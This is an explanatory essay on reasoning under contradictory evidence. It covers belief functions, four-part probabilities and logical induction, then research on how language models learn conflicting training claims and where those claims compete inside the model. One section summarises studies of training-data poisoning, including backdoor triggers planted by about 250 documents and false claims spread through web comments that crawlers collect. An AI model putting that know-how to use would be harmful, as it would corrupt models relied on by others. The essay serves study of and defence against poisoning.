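Dong and colleagues look for copying between sources by checking for shared mistakes. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time will give the same wrong blood group for only 3% of patients. If one copies 80% of its entries from the other, this rises to about 25%. Copying makes a shared error about eight times as likely, but a shared correct answer only 1.3 times as likely. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third, inaccurate one. A majority vote gets three employers wrong. Without the two copiers, it gets four right and ties on the fifth, and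 using the most accurate source to break the tie gives the correct answer.

But a system can count shared errors only if it already knows which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating how accurate the sources are and which answers are true, using each estimate to improve the other. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that this becomes circular when most sources are copiers, because the system then takes their shared errors for the truth. This is a practical problem for AI agents because those built on the same underlying model tend to make the same mistakes. The paper's method instead detects dependence from provenance, the record of where each answer came from, or from how often agents give the same answers, whether right or wrong.

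### The same number for conflict and ignorance

Suppose the two sources that disagree about the allergy are both 70% accurate. Their likelihood ratios, 7/3 and 3/7, cancel, so the clinic's credence returns to 0.5, the same as if nobody had written anything. Yet a doctor has good reason to treat conflicting records differently from missing ones, since a conflict means somebody made a mistake.

Bayesians can reply that a single credence was never meant to represent all the evidence. In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished between the balance of the evidence and its *weight*, meaning how much of it there is. A full probability distribution can record both. Suppose the clinic wants to know what share of patients with an allergy label are really allergic, and at first considers every share equally likely. Its best estimate is 0.5. After tests find ten patients allergic and ten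 not, the estimate is still 0.5, but each new result changes it less. One more allergic patient would have raised the estimate to 0.67 before the tests, but raises it only to 0.52 after them.

A single patient either has an allergy or doesn't, so there is no proportion to estimate, and the weight of the evidence has to show up in beliefs about the sources. Suppose each of two doctors is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. Before reading their notes, the clinic has a credence of 0.25 that both are careful. Two careful doctors would disagree only 18% of the time, so once the notes conflict, this credence falls to about 0.11. The clinic's credence that the patient has the allergy is the same as if it had no notes, but it now trusts both doctors less and should check their other entries.

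This reply works if the system stores its beliefs about sources along with its beliefs about patients. A full distribution gets large quickly, since 30 yes-or-no sentences allow more than a billion combinations. Much of the interest in other formalisms comes from wanting a small summary that still distinguishes conflict from ignorance.

### Belief functions and Zadeh's patient

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed *Dempster-Shafer theory* in the 1960s and 1970s. A reasoner divides a total *mass* of 1 among sets of possibilities. Mass on the set {A, not-A} represents evidence that doesn't favour either answer. The *belief* in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass on sets compatible with it. A clinic with no evidence puts all its mass on {A, not-A}, so A and not-A each have belief 0 and plausibility 1. Ordinary probabilities are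 the special case in which all the mass is on single possibilities. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring belief functions to some rival generalisations in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022).

Suppose the clinic gives each note a mass of 0.8 for what it claims and leaves 0.2 undecided. *Dempster's rule* combines the notes by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other:

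| | Second note: not-A (0.8) | Second note: undecided (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **First note: A (0.8)** | contradiction, 0.64 | A, 0.16 |
| **First note: undecided (0.2)** | not-A, 0.16 | undecided, 0.04 |

The rule discards the contradictory mass and scales the rest to sum to 1. The clinic ends with a belief of 0.44 in A and 0.44 in not-A, with 0.11 undecided. With no notes, both beliefs would have been 0, so the theory distinguishes conflict from ignorance.

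In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh gave a counterexample to Dempster's rule for combining evidence. Two doctors examine the same patient. The first gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The only diagnosis both allow is the tumour, with a combined mass of 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the tumour's mass up to 1, so the result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors thought one very unlikely.

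Defenders answer that this is the right conclusion from those inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion completely, and the second ruled out meningitis completely. If both are infallible, only the tumour is left, and Bayes's theorem gives the same result. The mistake was treating the doctors as infallible. Shafer's remedy is to *discount* each report by moving some of its mass to "undecided". Moving 10% gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 0.47 each, and the tumour 0.01.

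Others change the rule. Philippe Smets proposed leaving the contradictory mass on the empty set, as a measure of how badly the sources disagree. Bílková and colleagues relate this idea to their own treatment of contradictory evidence. Ronald Yager instead moved the contradictory mass to "undecided", which is cautious but makes strong disagreement look almost the same as having no evidence. Discounting is the better answer to Zadeh because it corrects the actual error, although it again requires estimating how reliable each source is.

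Standard belief functions assign "A and not-A" a belief of 0. This works when sources disagree with each other but each is consistent. But a single source can contradict itself, and it might be useful for a theory of evidence to record that too. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* gives the example of a witness in court.

### Dividing probability into four parts

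Another approach adds probabilities to FDE, the logic in which sources may have asserted a sentence, denied it, done both or done neither. J. Michael Dunn proposed a version in 2010, and *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) revised it to allow for learning. The revised model puts an ordinary probability measure over a set of states, each of which gives every sentence one of the four values.

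It helps to picture the states as 100 patient files, from which someone draws one at random:

| Part | What the file contains about the allergy | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| belief, *b* | only an assertion | 0.4 |
| disbelief, *d* | only a denial | 0.2 |
| uncertainty, *u* | neither | 0.1 |
| conflict, *c* | both | 0.3 |

The four parts always add up to 1. The probability of a sentence φ is the share of states that support it, with or without a denial:

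p(φ) = b + c

p(not-φ) = d + c

Here p(A) is 0.7 and p(not-A) is 0.5. They add up to 1.2, because in general the sum is 1 + *c* − *u*. A total above 1 therefore means there is more conflict than uncertainty, and a total below 1 means the reverse. The two probabilities can't replace the four parts, though, as the last two rows of this table show:

| Evidence | b, d, u, c | p(A) | p(not-A) | p(A and not-A) |
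|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| complete conflict | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| half assert, half deny | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| half silent, half contradictory | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With p(A and not-A), which equals *c*, anyone can work out all four parts.

Klein and colleagues need only three axioms for p: probabilities lie between 0 and 1; if φ entails ψ in FDE, ψ is at least as probable as φ; and p(φ and ψ) + p(φ or ψ) = p(φ) + p(ψ). These axioms are weak enough to let someone give every sentence a probability of 0.5. Dunn's stricter version calculated the parts of "φ and ψ" from the parts of φ and of ψ. Klein and colleagues show that this makes all sentences independent of each other, so learning about an allergy could never change anyone's opinion about a rash.

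Updating works much as it does in ordinary probability. Suppose some files mention an alert bracelet: 32 of the 40 that only assert the allergy, 2 of the 20 that only deny it, none of the 10 silent ones and 12 of the 30 contradictory ones. The probability that a file mentions a bracelet is 0.46. What happens next depends on what the clinic learns about the file:

- If it learns that the file asserts the allergy, it keeps the first and last groups, and the probability of a bracelet is 44/70, or 0.63. The probability of not-A is still 0.43, since some of those files also contain a denial.
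- If it learns that the file asserts the allergy and doesn't deny it, only the first group is left, and the probability is 0.8.
- If it learns that the file contradicts itself, the probability is 0.4.

The clinic can also learn something less definite, for instance that the shares have changed to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. It then rescales each group to its new size, which gives a probability of 0.54 for the bracelet. This extends a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. Rescaling can't enlarge a part that was zero, so a reasoner who starts by giving conflict zero probability can never come to recognise one by updating.

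Conflict can enter when reasoners merge their opinions. Let S be the claim that penicillin is safe for this patient. One doctor is sure of S and another is sure of not-S. Klein and colleagues describe five ways to combine them:

| Rule | p(S) | p(not-S) |
|---|---|---|
| equal average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| credulous: the higher value of each | 1 | 1 |
| cautious: the lower value of each | 0 | 0 |
| optimist: higher for S, lower for not-S | 1 | 0 |
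| pessimist: lower for S, higher for not-S | 0 | 1 |

They suggest the pessimist rule for testing whether a drug is safe, where a false "yes" is the worse mistake. The credulous rule records the conflict but, like FDE's own marks, it keeps the conflict no matter how many specialists later agree that the drug is safe. Of these rules, only averaging works for every sentence at once. Taking the higher value for S, for not-S and for "S and not-S" would give 1, 1 and 0, and the third axiom would then give "S or not-S" a probability of 2.

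Four-part probabilities describe the evidence well, but they aren't enough for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe penicillin. If p(A) and p(not-A) are both 1, the doctor still can't tell how likely the patient is to react. To work that out, the clinic has to estimate how often such files are right, as a Bayesian would. Klein and colleagues build their four-part probabilities on an ordinary probability measure, so the two approaches can be combined. The four parts can summarise the files, and a model of source reliability can turn that summary into a credence.

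In 2026, Borja Macías and colleagues extended the scheme to six parts, using a logic with the operator ∘ to divide both belief and disbelief into firm and ordinary kinds. Their example groups a country's residents by their views on the existence of God, and the six groups include convinced theists, theists with doubts, and people with reasons on both sides. In the clinic, if 15 of the 40 files that record the allergy and no denial of it rest on a test that the staff won't reopen, firm belief is 0.15 and ordinary belief is 0.25. The probability of ∘A is firm belief plus firm disbelief. The paper calls the firm parts "reliable", but ∘ marks only what someone is unwilling to revise. These parts therefore don't measure accuracy, and they would be high for a careless doctor who refused to reconsider a diagnosis.

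### Must rational beliefs be consistent?

Doctors often act on plain beliefs without working out a credence. One natural proposal is to believe whatever has a credence above some threshold, such as 0.9. David Makinson described a difficulty for such proposals in 1965. His example was a writer who believes every sentence in her book but apologises in the preface for the mistakes that must remain. She seems reasonable even though her beliefs can't all be true.

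Suppose a writer gives each of the 300 sentences in her book an independent probability of 0.99. The probability that they are all true is then about 0.05, so she should be 99% sure of each sentence and 95% sure that the book contains an error. These credences obey the laws of probability. An inconsistency appears only when she turns them into beliefs that each sentence is true and that the book contains an error. Similarly, a hospital with 10,000 allergy entries, each 99% likely to be right, should act on each entry while expecting about 100 to be wrong.

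This doesn't excuse every inconsistency. If several sentences can't all be true, at least one is false, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. If believing a sentence requires a credence of at least 0.99, an inconsistent set of beliefs must therefore contain at least 100 sentences. With a threshold of 0.9, it must contain at least ten. Nobody with coherent credences can believe both A and not-A if the threshold is above 0.5. A contradiction among a few beliefs therefore shows that at least one of them deserves less confidence, but a big file should be expected to contain contradictions that involve very many beliefs.

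The drawback is that the author can't freely combine her beliefs. AGM requires an agent who believes two sentences to believe that both are true, and if she keeps doing this, she will believe that the whole book is correct. She would then have to give up the apology or reject some sentence she has no particular reason to doubt. She could instead believe only what is certain, but that would leave her with almost nothing to write. Dropping the requirement is more sensible than any of these options, provided she is careful with long arguments, because a conclusion that depends on 100 premises, each with a credence of 0.99, could have a credence of almost 0.

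### Contradictions nobody has found yet

All of this assumes that the reasoner can tell which sentences are incompatible. Suppose a clinic gives a credence of 0.9 to each of five dosage rules, and a long calculation would show that the rules can't all be right. The clinic's credences already break the laws of probability, because its doubts add up to only 0.5 when they should add up to at least 1. The clinic can't know this until someone does the calculation, but standard probability theory requires it to have known from the start.

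*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem by describing a reasoner that assigns a price between 0 and 1 to every sentence each day, as if running a betting market, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard, though theirs is far too slow for practical use.

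It follows that the price of each sentence converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Prices go to 1 for sentences the theory proves and to 0 for those it refutes. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give high prices to new ones as they come up, even if proving them would take much longer. Similarly, if a program lists a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor learns to give a high price to the claim that each one is inconsistent before finding the contradiction. For a distant digit of pi that it can't yet calculate, it would settle on a price of about 0.1 for each possible value, unless it could find a pattern. None of these results gives a time by which the prices must be good.

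Logical induction also requires the theory it learns from to be consistent. A trader's profits count only in situations where everything proved so far is true. Once both A and not-A have been proved, no such situations exist, so any prices pass the test that no trader can make unlimited profits. An inconsistent set of notes entails every sentence in classical logic for the same reason. A clinic using a logical inductor would have to give it sentences such as "a doctor wrote A on 3 May", which stay consistent even when the doctors disagree.

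## Which of two contradictory claims does a language model learn?

A Bayesian clinic estimates separately how likely a doctor is to write that the patient is allergic and how likely the patient is to be allergic. Pretraining scores a language model only on the first kind of estimate. The score, called the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next, so lower is better.

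Suppose 70% of the documents about a patient state A, 30% state not-A, and nothing else distinguishes them. A model gets the lowest possible average loss, 0.61, by matching these frequencies and giving A a probability of 0.7. If it gives A a probability of 0.99 instead, its average loss rises to 1.39, because it does so badly on the 30% that state not-A. The null hypothesis is therefore that a model trained on contradictory claims reproduces how often each one appears, regardless of which is true.

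### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on models trained from scratch. The main training data contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other they all came from a single false rule for each type of problem. The models were trained on nothing else, so they had no other information about which solutions were right.

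Krestnikov measured the share of probability that a model gives to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-making program could have written for that problem, about 12 on average. Only one of them appears in the data, and it appears as often as the correct solution, so a model that reproduces these frequencies scores exactly 50%. The table also shows pair accuracy, a more common measure of how often a model rates the correct solution above one particular wrong one.

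| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, the largest of these models gives the correct solution a probability nine percentage points above its frequency in the training data. On a second set of problems, made by a different program, the correct solution got a probability of 59.4%. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favour errors, because small models put a lot of probability on solutions that never occurred in training. On data with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a probability of 64.1%, while the 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7%.

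When the wrong solutions followed a coherent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. The figures were slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter texts get more probability. On problems where the lengths matched, the figures ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, favored the correct solution 54.5–56.8% of the time against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a false rule, so greater size didn't strengthen the effect. Krestnikov also swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan", and again found no preference for the true version.

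An ideal reasoner would also be stuck at 50% between two coherent systems, since nothing in the data shows which one is real arithmetic. If the errors were random, it could do much better by noticing that only one solution to each problem follows a common rule. But half the solutions in the data are still wrong, so a model that gave all its probability to the correct ones would have a higher loss.

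### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the effect

Most of the 87.4% pair accuracy comes from the way wrong answers split their probability, so it is not strong evidence that training favours truth. If a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions and the model can't predict which one will appear, frequency matching gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then much more probable than any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for it.

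Krestnikov showed this by varying the number of false rules. Pair accuracy was 47% with one rule, 79% with two chosen at random for each problem, and 90% with ten. The share was about 48% with one or two rules and fell to 39% with ten.

Splitting random errors among many wrong answers does help someone who sees only the model's most likely answer. When the 86-million-parameter models generated solutions, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained on a coherent false rule got 35.5%. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one had a 36% share, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency. Coordinated mistakes all give the same answer, while independent ones scatter, much as they do in the Bayesian calculation for sources, where agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. When 60% of the solutions followed the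 false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

### An explanation that failed

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. Training a model to predict text is mathematically close to training it to compress text. A correct rule is a compact way to store thousands of answers, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. A coherent false rule is just as compact as a true one, so compression should not favour the true one. The idea also predicts that models should be less likely to learn a false rule if it takes more space to store.

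Krestnikov tested that prediction with a false multiplication rule that adds a number from a table, varying the table's size from 1 to 64 entries. The correct answer's share rose from 56% to 72% when measured against only the wrong answer in the data, but fell from 56% to 51% when measured against every wrong answer the table could produce. The apparent rise came from models that hadn't learned the table and spread their probability over its entries. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference depends on the length of the false rule.

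Predictability did better. In a further experiment, the list of possible wrong answers stayed the same and only the method of choosing one for each problem changed:

| How the data chose the wrong answer | Correct share, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| at random | 54.5–56.8% |
| by the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| by a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |

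An error that a model can learn to predict therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer, even though the wrong answers vary from problem to problem. A data-cleaning filter that looks for repetitive text could miss such errors. In a 474-million-parameter model, however, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the rule selected, by 65 to 35. The share may have dropped below 50% because the model assigned less probability to the correct answer and more to other wrong ones.

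Coherence alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one. With a single table entry, one false rule adds the same number to the first multiplication every time and leaves the rest of the working correct. This rule is as coherent as a rule can be, yet for reasons that remain unexplained, the correct solution got 55.6% against it in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest.

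### When the model already knows the answer

Most models trained on new documents have already been trained on trillions of tokens. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 established facts, such as the year the First World War ended, and varied how many of the texts gave a false answer.

| False texts | Responses favouring the false answer |
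|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

When the new texts were evenly split between true and false, the models still favored the true answer, presumably because of what they had learned before. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the effect of an even split.) But this earlier knowledge protected them only partly. When all the new texts were false, the rate began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

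The shifts came in jumps separated by long stable periods, whereas a Bayesian's credence would move a little with each report. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, which records only which answer is more probable, not by how much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured both after training a small Qwen2.5 model on false capital cities. For the countries the model still got right, the true capital's average advantage per token had shrunk from about 100 million to 1 to less than 1.2 to 1, a change that checking only the answers would have missed.

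Frequency also affects whether a model learns a fact at all. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often a person or place appeared in pretraining best predicted whether later training taught the model new facts about it. Models never learned the facts about some rare ones, so a model finetuned on a clinic's files might easily learn neither of two contradictory notes about an obscure patient. In one long run, recall of the new facts peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed, while the loss kept improving. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, found that learning and forgetting may also depend on when a fact first appears.

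### Does it matter who makes the claim?

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that developers pretrain models on documents without labels showing who wrote them. If a model learns to tell sources apart at all, it has to do so mainly by their style.

Models can learn which sources to trust if the data give them the chance. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages:

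1. The model read statements of who each alias stood for, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with the first string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.
2. The model read statements about new aliases, marked with the same two strings, but no questions or answers.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their statements contained the reliable string. Nothing in the second stage showed which string was reliable, so the model must have learned that in the first stage. The effect was small and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one test, the model did even better when the statements contained a string it had never seen before, which the researchers couldn't explain.

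Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for preferences that models already have after ordinary pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and finetuned LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of each, five in one style and five in another. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons. It favored newspapers over social media in 60.7% and good spelling over bad in 59.5%. All five biographies in a style made the same claim about each detail, so the splitting that inflates pair accuracy in Krestnikov's data doesn't occur here.

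Li and colleagues suspected that models favour newspapers because newspapers tend to agree with other texts. They added neutral biographies that supported either the newspapers or the novels. When the support was equal, the preference for newspaper style over novels almost disappeared, and when it was nine to one in favour of the novels, the preference reversed. The same method created preferences between invented newspapers.

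This learned trust is still a form of counting, applied to sources instead of claims. If most of the documents copy one mistaken source, that source will probably look reliable, as it does with the method of Dong and colleagues.

A later experiment found that the apparent credibility of documents hardly affected whether a model believed them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all presupposed a false claim. They then rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, fictional ones, or none. The model believed the claim equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic.

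These results are compatible. Li and colleagues gave their model equal numbers of conflicting biographies, so a slight cue could decide which version it learned. The 40,000 documents all agreed, and only older pretraining data contradicted them, so a famous name had little further effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes a similar limit within a single prompt, where models favour credible sources but repeating a less credible source's claim can reverse that preference.

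### How many false documents does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

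The 250-document figure shouldn't be applied directly to factual claims. A trigger phrase may appear nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns about it only from those 250 documents. A false claim about the capital of France would be contradicted by an enormous number of true statements. Claims about an obscure patient are more like the trigger phrase, since a handful of false notes could outnumber the true ones.

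Slocum and colleagues found that a model typically comes to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that implausible claims need more. When they held the total amount of training constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents many times worked about as well for plausible claims. For one implausible claim, however, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%. A Bayesian would give twenty readings of one document the same weight as a single reading, but training adjusts the model's parameters each time.

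Real misinformation can affect a model's answers even when it makes up a smaller share of the training text. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, under 2% of the training text, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

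Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183. To see which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct figure of 24, while passages that used the police's wording never did. Checking only for the false number would therefore miss many answers that tell the false story.

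They also tested whether models act on what they have learned. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. In a separate game, a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, and could only ask a model whether the capital was in a given group of four. The program chose the false capital in only 2.7–21.3% of games. The models had learned to complete a sentence with the false city much better than they had learned to use that information to answer the program's questions.

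Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how they can do this by posting comments on web pages, which web crawlers then collect. Rephrasing the documents before training offers some protection against backdoors, since one attack's trigger phrase survived in only 6.7% of the rephrased documents, but false claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%.

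### Can a correction undo the damage?

Honest mistakes can also persist after they are corrected. When the European Union corrects a law, it publishes a separate notice and leaves the original publication unchanged. A language model learns to predict that notice as it would any other text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines what happens to errors in EU laws, Internet standards and retracted papers in the datasets that developers use.

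Labelling a false document as false works in a prompt, because models readily recognise the warning, but mostly fails in training. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in blatantly false claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible false claims.

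Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got a similar result with stronger warnings at both the start and end of each document. One set of documents reported that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Across the tests, models trained on documents with these warnings identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. For the Sheeran story the rate was 22%, the same as for models trained without the warnings. Penman suggests that the warning may be too short compared with the document. Treating the victory as real makes hundreds of tokens about Sheeran's training and race easier to predict, while the warnings that it is false take up only a few dozen.

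Changing the training process works better than changing the text. Penman trained a set of small networks to adjust each weight update during finetuning so that the model learns the content as fiction. Models finetuned this way on documents without warnings called the claims fictional about 91% of the time. Slocum and colleagues also finetuned a model on chats that told it to pretend a false fact was true, and the model didn't believe the fact once that instruction was removed.

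A clinic that trains a model on "the following allergy entry is a mistake", followed by the entry, may therefore teach it the allergy. A plain statement that the patient isn't allergic is safer. Tian and Rizoiu compared training on true statements with leaving the subject out of further training. When they left it out, the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. After training on true statements, models that had learned false capitals preferred the true ones in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

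The correction didn't always carry over to the game. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the program then picked the right capital in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. With models that had never read the false statements but received the same further training, it was right in 88.4%. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. This could mean that contradictory data do less lasting harm than uniformly false data, but the experiments also differed in which false capitals they used and how often the statements appeared.

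## Where do competing facts meet inside a language model?

A model finetuned on both of the clinic's allergy notes gives some probability to each answer, but those probabilities don't show how the model stored the notes. Training may have blended them into one vague association or left two that compete when the model answers. Anyone who wants to correct the model needs to know which happened, because if there are two associations, the wrong one may still be in the weights after the model starts to favor the right answer. Researchers investigate this by examining the computation between the prompt and the answer.

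### Reading and changing the calculation

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, which researchers call the *residual stream*:

list after a layer = list before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The *MLP*, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a layer that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list by a fixed grid of weights, the *unembedding matrix*. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, which the model converts into a probability. Because the final list is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each layer or head added to a particular token's score.

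Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model answers "Paris". Researchers have three main ways to find out where that answer came from:

- The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to the list after an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Repeating this at every layer shows when "Paris" takes the lead.
- *Activation patching* copies numbers from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the numbers at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", those numbers were enough to change it.
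- *Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. If "Paris" becomes less probable, the component was contributing to the answer.

With the logit lens, researchers only observe the model, and a signal they can read may have no influence on the answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports such a signal, for the authority of a source, in Qwen2.5-7B. A pattern learned on facts about states identified the signal almost perfectly in facts about countries, yet transplanting the signal at a single layer had almost no effect on the answers. Patching does test influence, but only on the prompts researchers try. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a successful patch doesn't justify a general claim such as "layer 5 encodes location".

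### Two biographies of one person

Pham and colleagues invented people with conflicting biographies. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in another. The university names are nonsense so that no model could have learned them in pretraining. Each name also starts with a different token, so one token is enough to tell which biography the model's answer follows. The researchers used four models and compared each with a copy trained on only one biography per person.

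In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed both copies becoming more certain through the middle layers. Their *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, diverged only at about layer 40, after which it kept falling towards zero in the comparison copy but rose in the copy trained on contradictions. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

Pham and colleagues infer that the model selects an answer early and processes the contradiction only in the last layers. That is plausible, but the rival claim could be present earlier in a form that the logit lens misses. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers because, during training, the model applied the unembedding matrix only to the final list. A second measure, the difference between each layer's prediction and the final one, differed little between the two copies.

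The patching results are stronger evidence that the late layers matter. The researchers took prompts for which the model gave the second biography's answer, and tried to flip it to the first's by copying in activations from the comparison model as it processed the same prompt. They repeated the experiment with texts about real subjects. The table gives the share of answers that flipped when they patched either the most effective single layer or the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer.

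| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real subjects | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The most effective layer was always among the model's last four. GPT-2 XL looks resistant partly because 30 heads are a small share of its 1,200. When the researchers patched a percentage of heads instead of a fixed number, its results followed much the same curve as Llama's.

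These figures show that the late heads influence which claim the model outputs. They don't show that any head records which claim is true, since the patch only inserts numbers from a model that was never given the conflicting biography. The researchers also selected the 30 heads separately for each prompt, so a high success rate doesn't mean they found a fixed set of heads that controls the output across prompts.

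Patching was less effective on real subjects in every model. Pham and colleagues suggest that real names occur throughout the pretraining data, in contexts the researchers can't control, so fewer heads favour only one of the two answers. Setting just those specialised heads to zero flipped 82–99% of the three newer models' answers about invented people, but only 20–51% of their answers about real subjects. Even the real-subject conflicts were partly artificial, because the researchers swapped facts in the training texts to create them. Contradictions that a model picks up in ordinary pretraining could be even harder to influence.

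The researchers also looked for a *circuit*, a set of components that together perform one task, that might handle contradictions in general. If a model had one, the same heads should matter for most of the people it is asked about. Among people with two biographies, they found 5 heads in GPT-2 XL that were top contributors for at least half of them, and between 14 and 27 in each of the other models. Patching these shared heads flipped 5–52% of answers about invented people and 3–29% of answers about real subjects.

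Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that separate circuits retrieve the two claims and that the stronger signal determines the answer. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-4B, where shared heads flipped about half the answers for invented people. The researchers acknowledge that their search was coarse and a better one might find a common circuit.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar late effect for facts that change over time, where a model holds both an outdated answer and a current one. Patching in the first 60% of the layers rarely flipped the answer, but the success rate rose steeply after that. In the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the patch that raised the newer answer's probability also lowered the older one's. The effect peaked in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B but was spread over 14 layers in a Mistral model.

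### Memory heads and context heads

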